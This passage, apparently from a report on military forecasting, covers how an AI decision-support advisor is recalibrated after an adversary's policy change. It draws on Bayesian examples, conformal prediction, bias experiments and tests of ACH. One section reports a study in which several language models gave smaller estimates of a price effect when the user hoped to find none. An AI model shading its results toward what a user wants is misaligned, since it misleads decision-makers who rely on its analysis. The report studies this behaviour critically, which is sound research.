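Analysts applied this reasoning to the lull. One suggestion was that the removal of two senior generals, Zhang Youxia and Liu Zhenli, had led China to rethink military pressure on Taiwan, though the newsletter's writer was skeptical. Taiwan Security Monitor considered turmoil in the Chinese military and a fuel shortage caused by the fighting in the Middle East. It doubted both explanations because either should also have reduced Chinese activity in the East and South China Seas, which continued. This comparison is a good test, but it does not rule out a decision that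 concerned only Taiwan. For example, Beijing may have wanted calm before a planned meeting between Xi Jinping and Donald Trump.

A forecaster could see that the flight forecasts needed changing without knowing the cause, which remains uncertain. The cause matters more for predicting what comes next, because restraint before a summit could end within weeks, while a move from aircraft to coastguard ships could last for years.

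### How likely is a real change?

These checks take time, and users need a forecast in the meantime. Suppose the neighbor has a 2% chance of changing its policy in any month. The monitor raises an alarm in 70% of months in which a change occurs and in 5% of months in which none does. In 1,000 months there would be about 20 changes, of which the monitor would catch 14. It would also raise 49 false alarms in the other 980 months. Only 14 of the 63 alarms, or 22%, would be real:

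0.02 × 0.70 / (0.02 × 0.70 + 0.98 × 0.05) ≈ 0.22

The answer is low, even though the monitor catches 70% of changes and has a false alarm rate of only 5%, because months without a change are much more common than months with one. The calculation also leaves out earlier changes that the monitor missed and might still catch. After a long run of months without an alarm, including them raises the figure to about 30%.

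Each check that rules out an innocent explanation makes the remaining explanations more likely, including a real change. Suppose errors in the records cause 20 of the 49 false alarms, and a review would expose all 20. That leaves 29 false alarms and 14 real ones, so once an alarm has passed the review, the chance that it reflects a real change is 14 in 43, or about a third.

The monthly chance of change is the least certain of these numbers, and it strongly affects the answer. The forecasts in the last column combine the old and new rates of force, as the next paragraph explains.

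| Monthly chance of change | Chance that an alarm is real | Forecast of force after an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 7% | 12% |
| 2% | 22% | 17% |
| 5% | 42% | 23% |

Nobody needs to choose between the two models of the neighbor to make a forecast. The old one gives a forceful response a 10% chance and the rival gives it 40%. Weighting each by the chance that it is right gives

0.78 × 10% + 0.22 × 40% ≈ 17%

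This is the honest forecast for the next patrol, although neither model would produce it. It avoids two common mistakes: keeping the forecast at 10% until somebody proves that the policy has changed, and raising it to 40% because an alarm has sounded.

### Acting before anyone is sure

Whether a 17% chance of force is high enough to act on depends on the resources the action uses and the loss it prevents. Suppose that keeping a rescue force on standby uses resources worth one unit per patrol and prevents a loss of eight units if the neighbor responds with force. Without the precaution, the expected loss is eight units times the chance of force. The precaution is worthwhile when that exceeds one unit, so the chance of force must be above one-eighth, or 12.5%.

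In an ordinary month, with a 2% chance that the neighbor's policy has changed, the mixed forecast is 10.6% and the rescue force can stay at its base. After the alarm, the forecast is 17% and the rescue force should stand by, even though there is still a 78% chance that the policy has not changed. A commander who waits until a change is more likely than not would send out several patrols without protection that was worth providing.

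A moderately informative alarm is enough to have this effect. The forecast crosses 12.5% once the chance of a real change reaches 8.3%, so an alarm would justify the precaution even if the monitor had a false alarm rate of 15%. That monitor would also put the rescue force on standby in about one month out of six, and the crews might start to take the alarms less seriously.

The conclusion also depends on other assumptions. If the new policy is to use force against 20% of patrols instead of 40%, the mixed forecast is only 12.2%, just below the 12.5% threshold. If the rescue force would prevent the loss only half the time, the threshold doubles to 25%. The calculation also assumes that the precaution does not affect the neighbor, but visible helicopters on standby might look like preparations for an attack and could help cause the incident they are meant to limit. Where possible, the first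 response to an uncertain alarm should be one that the opponent cannot see or would not mind, such as shortening the patrol's route.

### Four ways to adjust the advisor

*Widening the forecast.* The 17% forecast is one example. An advisor that predicts a quantity, such as how many soldiers the neighbor will send, can give a wider range. This takes no new data and is easy to reverse, so it suits the first days after an alarm. But it does not correct the advisor's model of the neighbor, and a forecast that stays vague for months is of little use to people who have to plan patrols.

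One response to an alarm is to fall back on a simpler model, such as a count of recent responses. An elaborate model may depend on many relationships that held only under the old policy, while a count depends on fewer. Users still have to decide how much of the past to include. If the neighbor responded forcefully to 20 of the 200 earlier patrols and three of the latest five, the full record gives a rate of 23 in 205, or 11%, so the new evidence has almost no effect. The last five alone give 60%, which puts far too much weight on five patrols. A compromise is to treat the old record as if it were only 20 patrols with two forceful responses. Adding the new ones gives five in 25, or 20%. The choice of 20 is a judgment, but users can see it and argue about it. The simpler model also must not rely on the assumption that failed. If the neighbor has switched to drones, a forecast based on how its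 infantry behaved will be wrong however simple it is.

An alarm about the neighbor's intentions is a reason to suspend the uses that depend on predicting those intentions, but not to stop using the advisor to translate documents or calculate how far a helicopter can fly. In *Not Oracles of the Battlefield*, Probasco, Burtell and colleagues (2024) recommend limiting military decision-support systems to well-defined tasks and giving extra scrutiny to predictions that do not rest on well-understood physical laws. They note that models of shopping, traffic and supply chains began to fail in 2020 as the pandemic changed people's habits. The patrolling state might keep using the maps and patrol logs but stop using the 10% forecast to decide which patrols go without an escort. A list of uses to suspend is easier to agree on before an alarm. Rosen and Anderson-Samways note that the Pentagon's main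 directive on autonomous weapons does not cover decision-support systems, so it cannot supply that list.

Only retraining the model can give the advisor accurate forecasts of the new behavior, but it needs data that usually doesn't exist yet. Estimating a rate of force near 40% with a standard error of ten percentage points takes 24 patrols, or almost six months at one a week. A 95% margin of error of ten points takes about 92 patrols, or nearly two years. Retraining too early can also make things worse, because developers would discard good data if the alarm was false, or train the advisor to treat staged behavior as real if the opponent was being deceptive.

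The diagnosis should guide how the forecast is adjusted. Faulty input calls for correcting the record and rerunning the test, without changing the model. Suspected deception is a reason to give less weight to evidence the opponent can stage. New tactics may require tracking more kinds of activity, such as coastguard patrols as well as flights. After a change of aims or leaders, the advisor will probably have to rely on a mixed forecast or a simple count until there is enough new data.

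Users often cannot retrain a commercial language model. They can reverse the premise, as in the earlier test for hidden assumptions, but they should combine the resulting forecasts themselves so that they know how much weight the alarm receives.

### Ranges that widen after a miss

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that automatically widens any forecasting system's prediction into a range, based on the size of that system's past errors. Suppose the advisor predicts that 30 soldiers will shadow the next patrol, and nine in ten of its past forecasts were off by eight soldiers or fewer. The 90% range is then 22 to 38. The method works if the next error follows the same pattern as the past ones, but a change in the adversary's policy would disrupt that pattern.

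Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, removed the need for a stable pattern by adjusting the range after each result. Their method tracks the share of past errors that it leaves outside the range, which starts at the target of 10%:

new share = old share + step × (10% − miss)

A miss counts as 100% and a hit as 0%. Each miss lowers the share of past errors that the next range may leave out, so the range gets wider. Each hit raises that share slightly, and nine hits cancel one miss.

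Gibbs and Candès proved that the long-run rate of misses approaches 10% whatever the data look like, even if an enemy chooses the outcomes. They tested the method on the volatility of share prices, using a step of 0.005. They show results for four of 12 shares, chosen because the ordinary method clearly failed on them. For these four, which include the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis, the adaptive ranges kept close to 90% coverage when averaged over two years.

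Share prices arrive every trading day, but patrols are much less frequent. The proof limits the gap between the actual and target miss rates to at most (0.9 + step) / (step × number of forecasts), if the target is 10%. This gives very different results for a small and a large step:

| Step | Share left out after three misses in a row | Forecasts before the guarantee rules anything out | Forecasts to guarantee a miss rate within two points of 10% |
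|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 8.65% | about 200 | 9,050 |
| 0.05 | below zero | about 20 | 950 |

Three misses in a row barely change the range with the small step, but with the large step they push the share below zero and make the range unlimited for the next seven patrols. At one patrol a week, even the large step takes 18 years to provide the guarantee in the last column. These are worst cases, and the method will usually do better, but the mathematical guarantee is very weak in a crisis.

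Jun and Ohn (2025), in *Online Conformal Inference with Retrospective Adjustment for Faster Adaptation to Distribution Shift*, try to speed up the adjustment. They trace some of the delay to errors from forecasts made before the change. Each time a new result arrives, their method recalculates all the recent errors as if the latest model had made every forecast. In their tests, it kept coverage close to the target with ranges up to about 30% narrower than those of existing methods. It relies on a shortcut available only for certain kinds of regression, so it could not simply be added to a language model.

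Controlling the long-run miss rate too tightly makes the ranges worse. A perfect 90% range misses about 100 times in 1,000 forecasts, but luck typically moves the total by nine or ten. Gui, Barber and Ma (2026) show in *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* that a method which keeps the total much closer to 100 than this must keep making its ranges wider or narrower than they should be, even when nothing has changed. The adaptive method with a fixed step has this problem, and its ranges never settle down. Gui and colleagues also prove that a looser limit, which lets the total drift about as much as luck would, adds no error beyond what comes from learning from limited data.

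A more serious limit for warning is that, as *Adaptive Conformal Inference through the Lens of Blackwell Approachability* (2025) explains, the guarantee applies to the average over all forecasts instead of to each one. An advisor could be right on every quiet day, miss on every day of crisis and still reach 90%. Bastani, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Practical Adversarial Multivalid Conformal Prediction*, offer a method whose guarantees also hold within groups that the user specifies, such as large patrols or patrols near the village. This helps if the user has specified the right group and it contains enough cases.

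The method also works better for quantities than for yes-or-no events. If the only possible outcomes are calm and force, a 90% forecast set may contain only "calm". After a few misses it will contain both outcomes, so it can't be wrong but gives no information. For quantities and events alike, the forecast widens only after a miss, so the method offers no protection against the first surprise.

### When to trust the old model again

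An organization with no rule for ending a suspension may keep it for years or drop it as soon as it becomes inconvenient. One possible rule uses the numbers from the border case. After the alarm, the chance of a new policy is 22%. Each calm patrol multiplies the odds of a new policy by two-thirds, and each forceful response multiplies them by four. Three calm patrols in a row bring the chance below 8.3%, at which point the rescue force can stand down. Seven bring it below 2%, its level before the alarm, and the advisor can return to its normal uses. Each forceful response adds three or four calm patrols to the wait.

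The patrolling state should write the rule down before the next alarm, with two conditions. First, only new patrols count, not re-readings of old ones. Second, if the reviewer suspects deception, calm patrols are not enough, because calm is easy to fake. In September 2023, Israeli officers took a quiet week as evidence that Hamas had been deterred. At least one indicator that is hard to fake, such as the bridging equipment staying in its distant depot, should also point to restraint.

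Behavior must also return to what the old model predicted, not just move toward it. Chinese flights near Taiwan rose from 173 in March 2026 to 229 in April, according to Taiwan Security Monitor, but that was still far below the 546 in April 2025. Zhang reports a total for the first half of 2026 that averages about 222 flights a month, so April's figure was close to a new, lower average. A forecaster who restored the 2025 model in April would have expected more than twice as many flights as occurred.

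If the advisor has not met the conditions for using the old model again after a fixed period, perhaps 25 patrols, its developers should retire the model and stop waiting for the old pattern to come back. By then they would have just about enough new data for a first rough estimate of the neighbor's current rate of force.

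## How users respond when the advisor may be wrong

A corrected forecast helps only if its readers change their minds by roughly the right amount. They may keep an outdated view despite good evidence of change, or drop a sound one after a single odd event. Psychologists have measured both mistakes in a simplified task with colored balls.

### Reacting too little and too much

*Detecting Regime Shifts* (Massey and Wu, 2005) reports three experiments run at the University of Chicago. A computer drew balls from an urn with mostly red balls, and at some point it might switch permanently to one with mostly blue balls. Participants saw each ball but not the urn. In the first experiment, 40 people watched series of ten balls and estimated after each ball the probability that the switch had happened. The researchers paid them according to their accuracy.

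Participants knew how informative the balls were and how likely a switch was before each draw. A blue ball was 1.5, 3 or 9 times as likely to come from the blue urn as from the red one, and the chance of a switch ranged from 2% to 20%. These two numbers are enough to calculate the correct answer, using the same two-step update as in the Bayesian monitor for the border. If the first two balls are blue, the chance that the urn has changed is 7% with the least informative balls and the rarest switches, and 97% with the most informative balls and the most frequent switches.

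People's answers varied too little between such settings. They reacted mainly to the balls and gave too little weight to the process that produced them. Massey and Wu call this system neglect. As a result, people tend to react too little when signals are precise and change is common, and too much when signals are noisy and change is rare. The same habit appears in simpler problems. Suppose a coin lands heads either 70% or 30% of the time. Getting 32 heads in 60 tosses is stronger evidence for the heads-biased coin than getting four in five, with a likelihood ratio of about 30 compared with 13, but the shorter series looks more convincing.

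The first experiment is weaker evidence for this than it looks. In the most informative and changeable setting, a blue ball should typically have raised people's estimate by 23 percentage points, but it raised it by 12. In the noisiest and most stable setting, it should have raised the estimate by 6 points, but it raised it by 2. The shortfall was larger in the first setting mostly because the correct revision was larger. As a share of the correct revision, the shortfall was slightly larger in the noisy, stable setting.

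The second experiment removed this problem. Massey and Wu chose series for which the correct final answer was always close to 40%, 50% or 60%, whatever the setting. For example, the correct answer after three red balls and then three blue ones was 41% when balls were uninformative and switches rare. It was almost the same after red, red, blue, red, blue, red when balls were informative and switches common. Random errors alone should have produced similar mistakes across settings, but 29 of the 32 participants mostly erred in the predicted pattern.

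In the third experiment, 50 students predicted the color of the next ball. They should have started predicting blue once the blue urn became more likely than the red one. In the most informative and changeable setting, they waited on average until the chance of the blue urn was 90%. In the noisiest and most stable setting, they switched on average when it was only 11%.

System neglect concerns how people's reactions differ between settings. Whether they reacted too little or too much overall depended on the task. When people stated probabilities, they revised too little in 11 of 12 settings, but when they made predictions, they changed their minds 42% more often than they should have. Massey and Wu suggest that people who state a number can adjust their previous one slightly, whereas a choice between red and blue allows no small adjustments. The staff of a border command might likewise look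 complacent when asked for a probability and nervous when asked whether to cancel a patrol.

Practice helps only a little. In *Learning to detect change*, Li, Massey and Wu (2025) gave each of 240 students a single setting for 20 series and told them after each series when the switch had occurred. The predicted pattern held in 43 of 48 comparisons between settings, and still held in 40 of 48 during the last four series. Most of the improvement came where the balls were highly informative. Elsewhere the feedback was often misleading, because the response that would have worked best in one series did badly in the next. A separate group, Seifert, Ulu and Guha, found a similar pattern in pricing decisions in *Decision Making Under Impending Regime Shifts* (2023).

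On the border, a forceful response is four times as likely under the new policy as under the old one. If the neighbor changes its policy about once in 100 patrols, one such response raises the chance of a new policy from zero to about 4%. If a recent coup has raised the chance of a change to 20% per patrol, the same response raises the chance of a new policy to 50%. Staff who see only a report of warning shots are likely to react too similarly in the two cases. An advisor could reduce this problem by showing, beside each incident, how often policy changes in such conditions.

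The experiments can't show how much this would help. Participants had no advisor, and nobody was choosing the balls to mislead them. They also knew the exact chance of a switch, which border staff would have to estimate.

### Following bad advice and rejecting good advice

People who use an advisor can make two further mistakes. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should count against it, and algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject a machine's advice despite good evidence that it is reliable. Automation bias and errors in the Patriot missile system's automated tracking and identification helped cause two accidents that killed three people in 2003. Algorithm aversion contributed to deaths in 1988, when the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. The crew had rejected the combat system's identification of the aircraft, which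 *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes as correct.

The largest experiment on national security is now a historical baseline, because its fieldwork took place in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy. They then received a suggestion from either an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst" and could change their answer. They were told that the source had either been tested extensively or was still in training.

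People with a moderate level of AI knowledge, familiarity and experience changed their answer after AI advice 25% of the time, compared with about 20% for those with the least and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a sign that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. But they assigned right and wrong suggestions at random, and about half were right, so changing an answer was not necessarily a mistake. The rates measure how easily each group was influenced, not how well it used the advice.

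Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the aircraft against a guide, the cadets were less likely to switch to a wrong answer on the AI's advice. After adjusting for age, practice scores and other differences, the researchers estimate that wrong advice misled cadets 8% of the time and the others 18%.

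This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that military training made the difference. The cadets had chosen a military career, knew more about AI and took the survey three years later. They also did much better in the practice rounds, though the adjusted estimate accounts for that.

The study's figures for algorithm aversion are harder to accept. Kahn and colleagues report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of rounds, and conclude that aversion was far more common than bias. They say they counted only rounds in which the AI contradicted the person's first answer, but their count of 1,592 rounds for the public is close to the expected total of easy rounds with AI advice, about 702 × 5 × 4/9, or 1,560. If the count includes all of those rounds, many of the recorded rejections came from people whose first answer was already correct.

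Participants in this design could also follow a bad suggestion, but they could not make the mistake that matters most for warning, which is failing to act because the machine had raised no alarm. A border advisor that keeps forecasting 10% after the neighbor has changed its policy can lead its users to make that mistake.

Users are more likely to over-rely on an advisor with a good record. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review of research on automation bias, which found that people made more errors of this kind with a consistently accurate system than with one whose accuracy varied. Users who have seen an advisor forecast 200 patrols well have learned to see checking as a waste of time. Neither aircraft experiment tested that situation, since participants had not used the advisor for long and the aircraft never changed. Researchers therefore still largely have to infer how people use a trusted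 AI on cases unlike its training data.

### When the advisor follows its user

Unlike the advisors discussed so far, a language model may give an answer that depends on what its user hopes to hear. Allen and Peterson (2026), in *Intelligence Without Integrity*, tested 14 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI on invented data about hospital prices before and after a merger. Because they had generated the data, they knew that prices rose by about 7% to 10% in three departments and not at all in three others. The effects appeared gradually, so a simple comparison of averages would give the wrong answer.

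Every model could write and run code to analyze the data. The neutral prompt began "I want to determine whether hospitals raise prices post merger." In two others, the user instead wanted to show that hospitals did, or did not, raise prices. The data and the factual question stayed the same. Most models answered each prompt 30 times, and the researchers repeated the test with the hospitals relabeled as shops, which brought the total to 2,160 responses.

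Allen and Peterson measured "intelligence" by how close a model's estimates were to the truth under the neutral prompt. They measured "integrity" by how far the estimates moved when the user wanted to find no effect:

shift = (neutral estimate − estimate under pressure) / neutral estimate

A model that reports a 4% rise when asked neutrally and 1% under pressure has a shift of 0.75. The models that were most accurate under the neutral prompt often shifted most. Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok-4 all reported much smaller effects when the user hoped for none. The paper suggests that a more capable model has more opportunities to reach the desired result because it can identify more ways to analyze the data and more hints about what the user wants.

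That explanation is plausible but untested. Fourteen models from four companies are a small sample, and companies train their best models differently from their older ones in many ways. The prompt is also ambiguous, because someone who writes "I want to show" may be asking for the best case for one side. Even then, a model should report the estimate correctly. Allen and Peterson limit their claim to formal data analysis and do not extend it to strategic judgment. The companies have since released stronger models, which may resist pressure better or worse.

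Still, the same weakness could keep users relying on an outdated adversary model. Suppose an officer on the border is 90% sure that the neighbor still follows its old policy and asks the advisor to explain why recent incidents do not indicate a change. If asked neutrally, the advisor would support the old policy 90% of the time when it still holds and 30% of the time when it does not, so its support would have a likelihood ratio of 3. With the officer's wording, it would support the old policy 90% of the time in either case, so the ratio would be 1. An officer who doesn't notice the difference will treat each supporting answer as if the ratio were still 3. Two such answers will raise the officer's confidence from 90% to almost 99%, although neither contains any evidence about whether the policy has changed.

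The error can then spread if the officer puts the advisor's explanation into a report that the advisor receives as a source the following week. *AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (Hughes, Carter and colleagues, 2024), a study for Britain's Joint Intelligence Organisation and its signals intelligence agency GCHQ, describes a related loop. If users rate an AI system more highly when it confirms what they already believe, and developers train it on those ratings, it will confirm their beliefs more often.

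Allen and Peterson recommend asking the same question in neutral, confirming and disconfirming forms and checking whether the conclusion stays the same. In the earlier test, reversing a premise, for example by saying that the neighbor no longer wants to avoid a fight, ought to change the forecast because the premise is relevant. In this test, any change caused by the user's hopes is an error because those hopes are irrelevant to the forecast. It also helps if someone with no stake in the answer writes the question.

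### Ways to show doubt

Users can allow for an advisor's weaknesses only if they can see when its forecast is doubtful. There are at least four ways to show them:

| Display | What a user on the border might see | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| A probability | "17% chance of force" | It doesn't reveal whether the model itself is in doubt |
| A warning that the case is unfamiliar | "Only 3 of 200 past patrols were this large" | Users stop reading a warning that appears every week |
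| A rival forecast | "10% under the old policy, 40% under a new one" | Users pick the figure that suits them |
| The user's own forecast first | An empty box, and the advisor's figure only after the user fills it in | Users defend what they wrote |

No experiment seems to compare all four, so the evidence for each is indirect. Hughes and colleagues' work is the best source on what senior officials want. They consulted 30 analysts and officials, then ran an exercise in which 16 senior British officials responded to a fictional AI system's reports on election security.

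The officials were far more skeptical of the AI's reports than they would normally be of other intelligence. They trusted AI more to identify an event than to explain its cause, and they wanted confirmation from sources that people could interpret. Only a minority asked for technical details. They may have been more careful than usual because researchers were watching, and the exercise dates from January 2024, when AI was much less familiar in government.

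Hughes and colleagues recommend giving decision-makers a simple assessment, with technical information available on request. Analysts would reduce a model's many performance measures to two, its accuracy and its historical consistency, and then to a single confidence rating. That rating would help them choose among the standard terms British intelligence uses for probability and confidence. One interviewee said a report has "gone wrong" if it requires any skill or interpretation from its reader.

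That advice suits busy ministers while the adversary's behavior is stable, but it works badly when the adversary changes, because the rating is based on past performance. An advisor that had been accurate and consistent over 200 patrols would have its highest rating on the day the neighbor changed its policy. A single figure also combines two kinds of doubt. With a 10% forecast, the outcome of the next patrol is uncertain even if the adversary model is right, and the model may also be wrong.

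A better summary would separate the two: "The chance is 10% if the old policy still holds and 40% if it has changed. There is a 22% chance that it has changed, so the overall chance is 17%." This gives both the probability that the policy has changed and a rival forecast for that case. A minister can use the overall figure, and an analyst can dispute any of the others. The rival forecast must rest on a different assumption about the neighbor.

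In the aircraft experiments, West Point cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the source was described as extensively tested "under these conditions" as when testing was described as still under way. The young people in the public sample responded almost identically to the two descriptions. A warning that testing is incomplete may therefore influence trained staff but not others. The descriptions were unrelated to whether the advice was right, so the experiments cannot show that paying attention to such warnings improves decisions.

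A warning also needs to be specific. A count of similar past cases gives users something to judge, whereas "This case may differ from the training data" is true of almost every case. Massey and Wu's results suggest that people will react to such a general warning about equally whether change is rare or common.

Recording the user's forecast before showing the advisor's protects against anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to the first figure one sees. Hughes and colleagues warn that an early AI report of an imminent attack could keep influencing decision-makers after human analysts have concluded that the risk is lower. Both aircraft experiments asked for an answer before giving advice, which let the researchers see that the advice had changed it. On the border, the same record would show whether staff ever disagree with the advisor, and who turns out to be right. However, an officer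 with an outdated view may become more attached to it after writing it down. The language model should not see the officer's forecast either, because it might adjust its own to match.

### Devil's advocates and dissenters

A good display does little if the people who see the problem cannot get anyone to act on it. After the surprise attack of 1973, Israeli military intelligence created a small unit, often called the devil's advocate unit, to argue against its prevailing assessments. The attack of 2023 still surprised Israel, so such a unit is not enough, though it may still have helped, since nobody can count the mistakes it may have prevented in the fifty years between.

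Disagreement on demand can be weak evidence that an assessment is wrong. Suppose 5% of assessments are seriously wrong, and a devil's advocate objects to all of those and to 95% of the sound ones. An objection then raises the chance that an assessment is wrong from 5% to only 5.2%, and a commander would be right to give it little weight. If a reviewer objects to half of the wrong assessments and only a tenth of the sound ones, an objection raises the chance to 21%. But that reviewer misses half of the errors, probably the ones that follow from assumptions the whole organization shares. Israel's red teams missed errors of this kind in 2023.

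One way around this is to judge devil's advocates by the evidence they find rather than by whether they object. On the border, the unit would have to name an observation that the old policy makes unlikely, estimate how unlikely it is, and predict what will happen in the next month if the policy has changed. Over several years, the patrolling state could check how often those predictions came true. That record would also help commanders tell a useful unit from one that objects out of duty.

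Protected dissent means that people can challenge an assessment without harming their careers. That would not have been enough in 1973, when a lieutenant wrote down his doubts and a superior failed to forward them. Dissenters also need a way to bypass their superiors and a right to a written answer. This would also produce more false alarms, because people who are wrong could use the same process. Asking each dissenter for a dated prediction would make the additional challenges easier to handle. Protected dissent would probably still have done little in 2023, when few analysts disagreed.

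If the reviewer of the border forecast works for the officer who relies on it, that officer can suppress the review. The reviewer should instead report to someone higher up who does not have to defend the forecast. AI adds a new way for even a separate office to lose its independence. If the reviewers use the same language model as the main team, or read only its summaries, they may repeat its mistakes. They need the original patrol logs and, if possible, a model from a different developer. A different model only partly solves the problem, because different models learn from much of the same text.

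### Reliability and fit

These problems lie partly in the advisor, partly in its users and partly in the organization around them. In *From Reliability to Fit*, a commentary for the US Army War College, Pfaff (2026) argues that armed forces should therefore stop judging military AI mainly by its reliability. Reliability is a sensible standard for a system that recognizes enemy vehicles, since people can check its answers and retrain it if it was wrong. Pfaff thinks it is much less useful for predictions of what an enemy intends, because a good plan can fail and a successful one may have rested on a chance correlation.

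Pfaff borrows the economists John Kay and Mervyn King's distinction between puzzles, which have a right answer that more data can help find, and mysteries, which do not. For mysteries, Pfaff would ask how well the whole combination of people, software and procedures fits its environment in three respects. *Representational fit* is whether the combination detects relevant information and presents it clearly. *Inferential fit* is whether it produces plausible explanations that suit the situation. *Adaptive fit* is whether those explanations lead to timely decisions, and whether the results lead people to revise their understanding.

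On the border, the advisor could be perfectly reliable by the usual tests and still fail all three. If nobody records the neighbor's drone flights, representation fails. If the advisor and its users explain every incident as a reaction to larger patrols, inference fails. If even a good alarm sounds but the commander has no authority to change the route, adaptation fails.

Pfaff also explains why better software alone may not solve the problem. Drawing on a book by the philosopher John Zerilli and colleagues, he argues that AI can be most dangerous when it is most reliable, because people stop paying attention and gradually lose the skills they would need to take over. This agrees with the evidence that consistent accuracy encourages automation bias, and it is a reason to test how users respond when normally reliable software fails.

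The argument goes too far in treating predictions about an enemy as mysteries. A government's intentions may remain disputed forever, but analysts can score a forecast of whether the next patrol will meet force. Pfaff doesn't say how to measure fit, and without a measure almost any organization could claim to have it. He compares trust in such a system to a predator's trust in its senses, which need to be only good enough for it to catch the prey it needs to survive. That comparison suits routine decisions better than strategic warning, where a single miss can be catastrophic.

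The patrolling state could measure its staff's response in an exercise. Staff would use the advisor as usual against a simulated neighbor, and in some runs the organizers would secretly change the neighbor's policy. The organizers would record how many patrols passed before the staff changed their orders, and how often the staff changed them when the policy had stayed the same. Suppose the software takes ten patrols to raise an alarm and the staff take another eight to act on it. A rule that halved the staff's delay would then save four patrols, more than a better algorithm that saved two.

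## Whether these methods improve calibration

Intelligence agencies adopted structured techniques mainly because they seemed sensible. After the September 11 attacks and the 2003 invasion of Iraq, a US law made the techniques mandatory, and other Western countries made similar reforms. Few researchers had checked whether the techniques made judgments more accurate. Most of the experiments since then have tested ACH, in which analysts rate each piece of evidence against every hypothesis, and they give little reason to think it improves analysts' probability estimates.

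### Fifty analysts and four tribes

Mandel and colleagues gave 50 British intelligence analysts a problem with a calculable answer. Most were new to the job, with an average of 14 months' experience. Half, chosen at random, completed their scheduled ACH training first and had to follow the method's eight steps. The other half got two blank pages and worked however they liked.

The analysts had to work out which of four tribes a person from an invented region belonged to. The tribes made up 5%, 20%, 30% and 45% of the population. The analysts learned 12 facts about the person, such as age and language, and how common each was in every tribe. If the facts are treated as independent, Bayes' rule gives the tribes probabilities of 8%, 15%, 46% and 31%. The third tribe is therefore more likely than the fourth, even though the fourth is larger.

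The ACH group's probabilities were off by 26 percentage points on average, and the other group's by 21. If ACH made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 14% of the time, so the experiment does not show that ACH does harm, but it also gives no sign of a benefit. The ACH group was no better at ranking the tribes by likelihood, although ACH is designed to produce a ranking.

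ACH did help analysts judge how useful each fact was. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.68 with how much each fact improves the chance of naming the right tribe, compared with only 0.17 for analysts working without ACH. But the better ratings did not make the ACH group's probabilities more accurate. Among the analysts working without ACH, those who rated the facts better also gave more accurate probabilities, while in the ACH group there was almost no such link. Mandel and colleagues speculate that ACH trains people to compare hypotheses one fact at a time but gives them a poor rule for combining the facts.

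Both groups did badly. The average analyst was off by 23 points. An analyst who gave each tribe 25% would have been off by 13.5 points, and one who ignored all 12 facts and copied the population shares would have been off by 9.5.

Part of the trouble was that the analysts' four probabilities, which should have totaled 100%, added up to an average of 154% without ACH and 177% with it. When the same analysts judged only whether the person came from a friendly or a hostile tribe, the totals were 98% and 95%. People give a possibility more total probability when they judge its parts separately, which psychologists call the unpacking effect.

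After the analysts had answered, the researchers adjusted each analyst's four numbers to total 100%, which cut the average error from 23 points to 15. Averaging the adjusted numbers of all 50 analysts cut the error to 9 points, 61% below the original. Most of the gain from averaging came from the first three analysts.

The 61% is less impressive than it sounds, because copying the population shares would have given about the same 9-point error. Averaging also reduced the error of randomly generated numbers by a similar amount, because it pulls them toward 25% each, which is fairly close to the correct probabilities in this problem. But averaging more analysts' estimates also brought the order of the tribes closer to the correct one. Averaging random numbers did not improve the order, and copying the population shares would have put the wrong tribe first.

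### Other tests of ACH

Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, examined what the same 50 analysts wrote while they worked in the same experiment. The study found mixed evidence on whether ACH reduced confirmation bias, the tendency to favor evidence for what one already believes. The trained analysts did not follow all the steps, so the study may not have tested ACH fairly. But people who skip steps straight after training, with no deadline, will probably skip them during a crisis as well.

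Another objection is that real evidence does not come with exact percentages. *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence* (Karvetski and Mandel, 2020) therefore used vaguer evidence, asking 227 Canadian university graduates to judge whether graffiti suspects in six invented police cases were gang members or street artists. Each case contained a background check that called one answer "likely" or "highly likely", and claims from two informants, graded on a reliability scale that NATO uses. The participants first said what probability each term meant to them, so that Karvetski and Mandel could calculate what each person should have concluded from their own reading of the evidence.

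ACH gave no advantage on any measure. The cases came in pairs that were identical except that the labels "gang member" and "street artist" were swapped, so a consistent person would have swapped their answers too. ACH users' answers differed by 22 points on average and the others' by 18, a gap just short of statistical significance. Both groups were also too cautious. Their own readings of the evidence implied probabilities averaging 33 points from 50%, but the probabilities they gave, once adjusted to total 100%, averaged only 13 points from it. Massey and Wu found similarly small revisions when people stated probabilities in the urn experiments.

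ACH users also gave weight to worthless evidence. A claim that the user considered no better than a coin toss still moved the scores in the matrix about a third as much as a claim the user considered certain. Karvetski and Mandel report that in an earlier experiment they ran with Daniel Irwin, ACH users tended to treat two perfectly correlated clues as independent. In the border example, that would mean counting the call-up and the fuel movement as separate evidence when a single order caused both.

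The 2020 experiment measured consistency, not accuracy, because the invented cases had no known answer. The participants were not analysts, and they learned ACH from one slide and on-screen instructions. The same few researchers also ran most of the larger experiments, so independent tests would be valuable. Martha Whitesmith's 2019 study, one of the few independent tests, found that ACH did not reduce confirmation bias.

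Analysts may also need less protection from confirmation bias than Heuer assumed. Of 62 Dutch intelligence analysts and officer cadets, about two-thirds weighed the evidence both for and against each hypothesis, and only 19% relied on supporting evidence alone. They worked from tables that already labeled each item as consistent or inconsistent, which makes the task easier than real analysis. In a companion experiment, 161 students and staff at a British university evaluated hypotheses in different layouts. Those whose tables listed the hypotheses down the side, rather than across the top as in ACH, were the least likely to rely on supporting evidence alone.

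### Coverage and calibration

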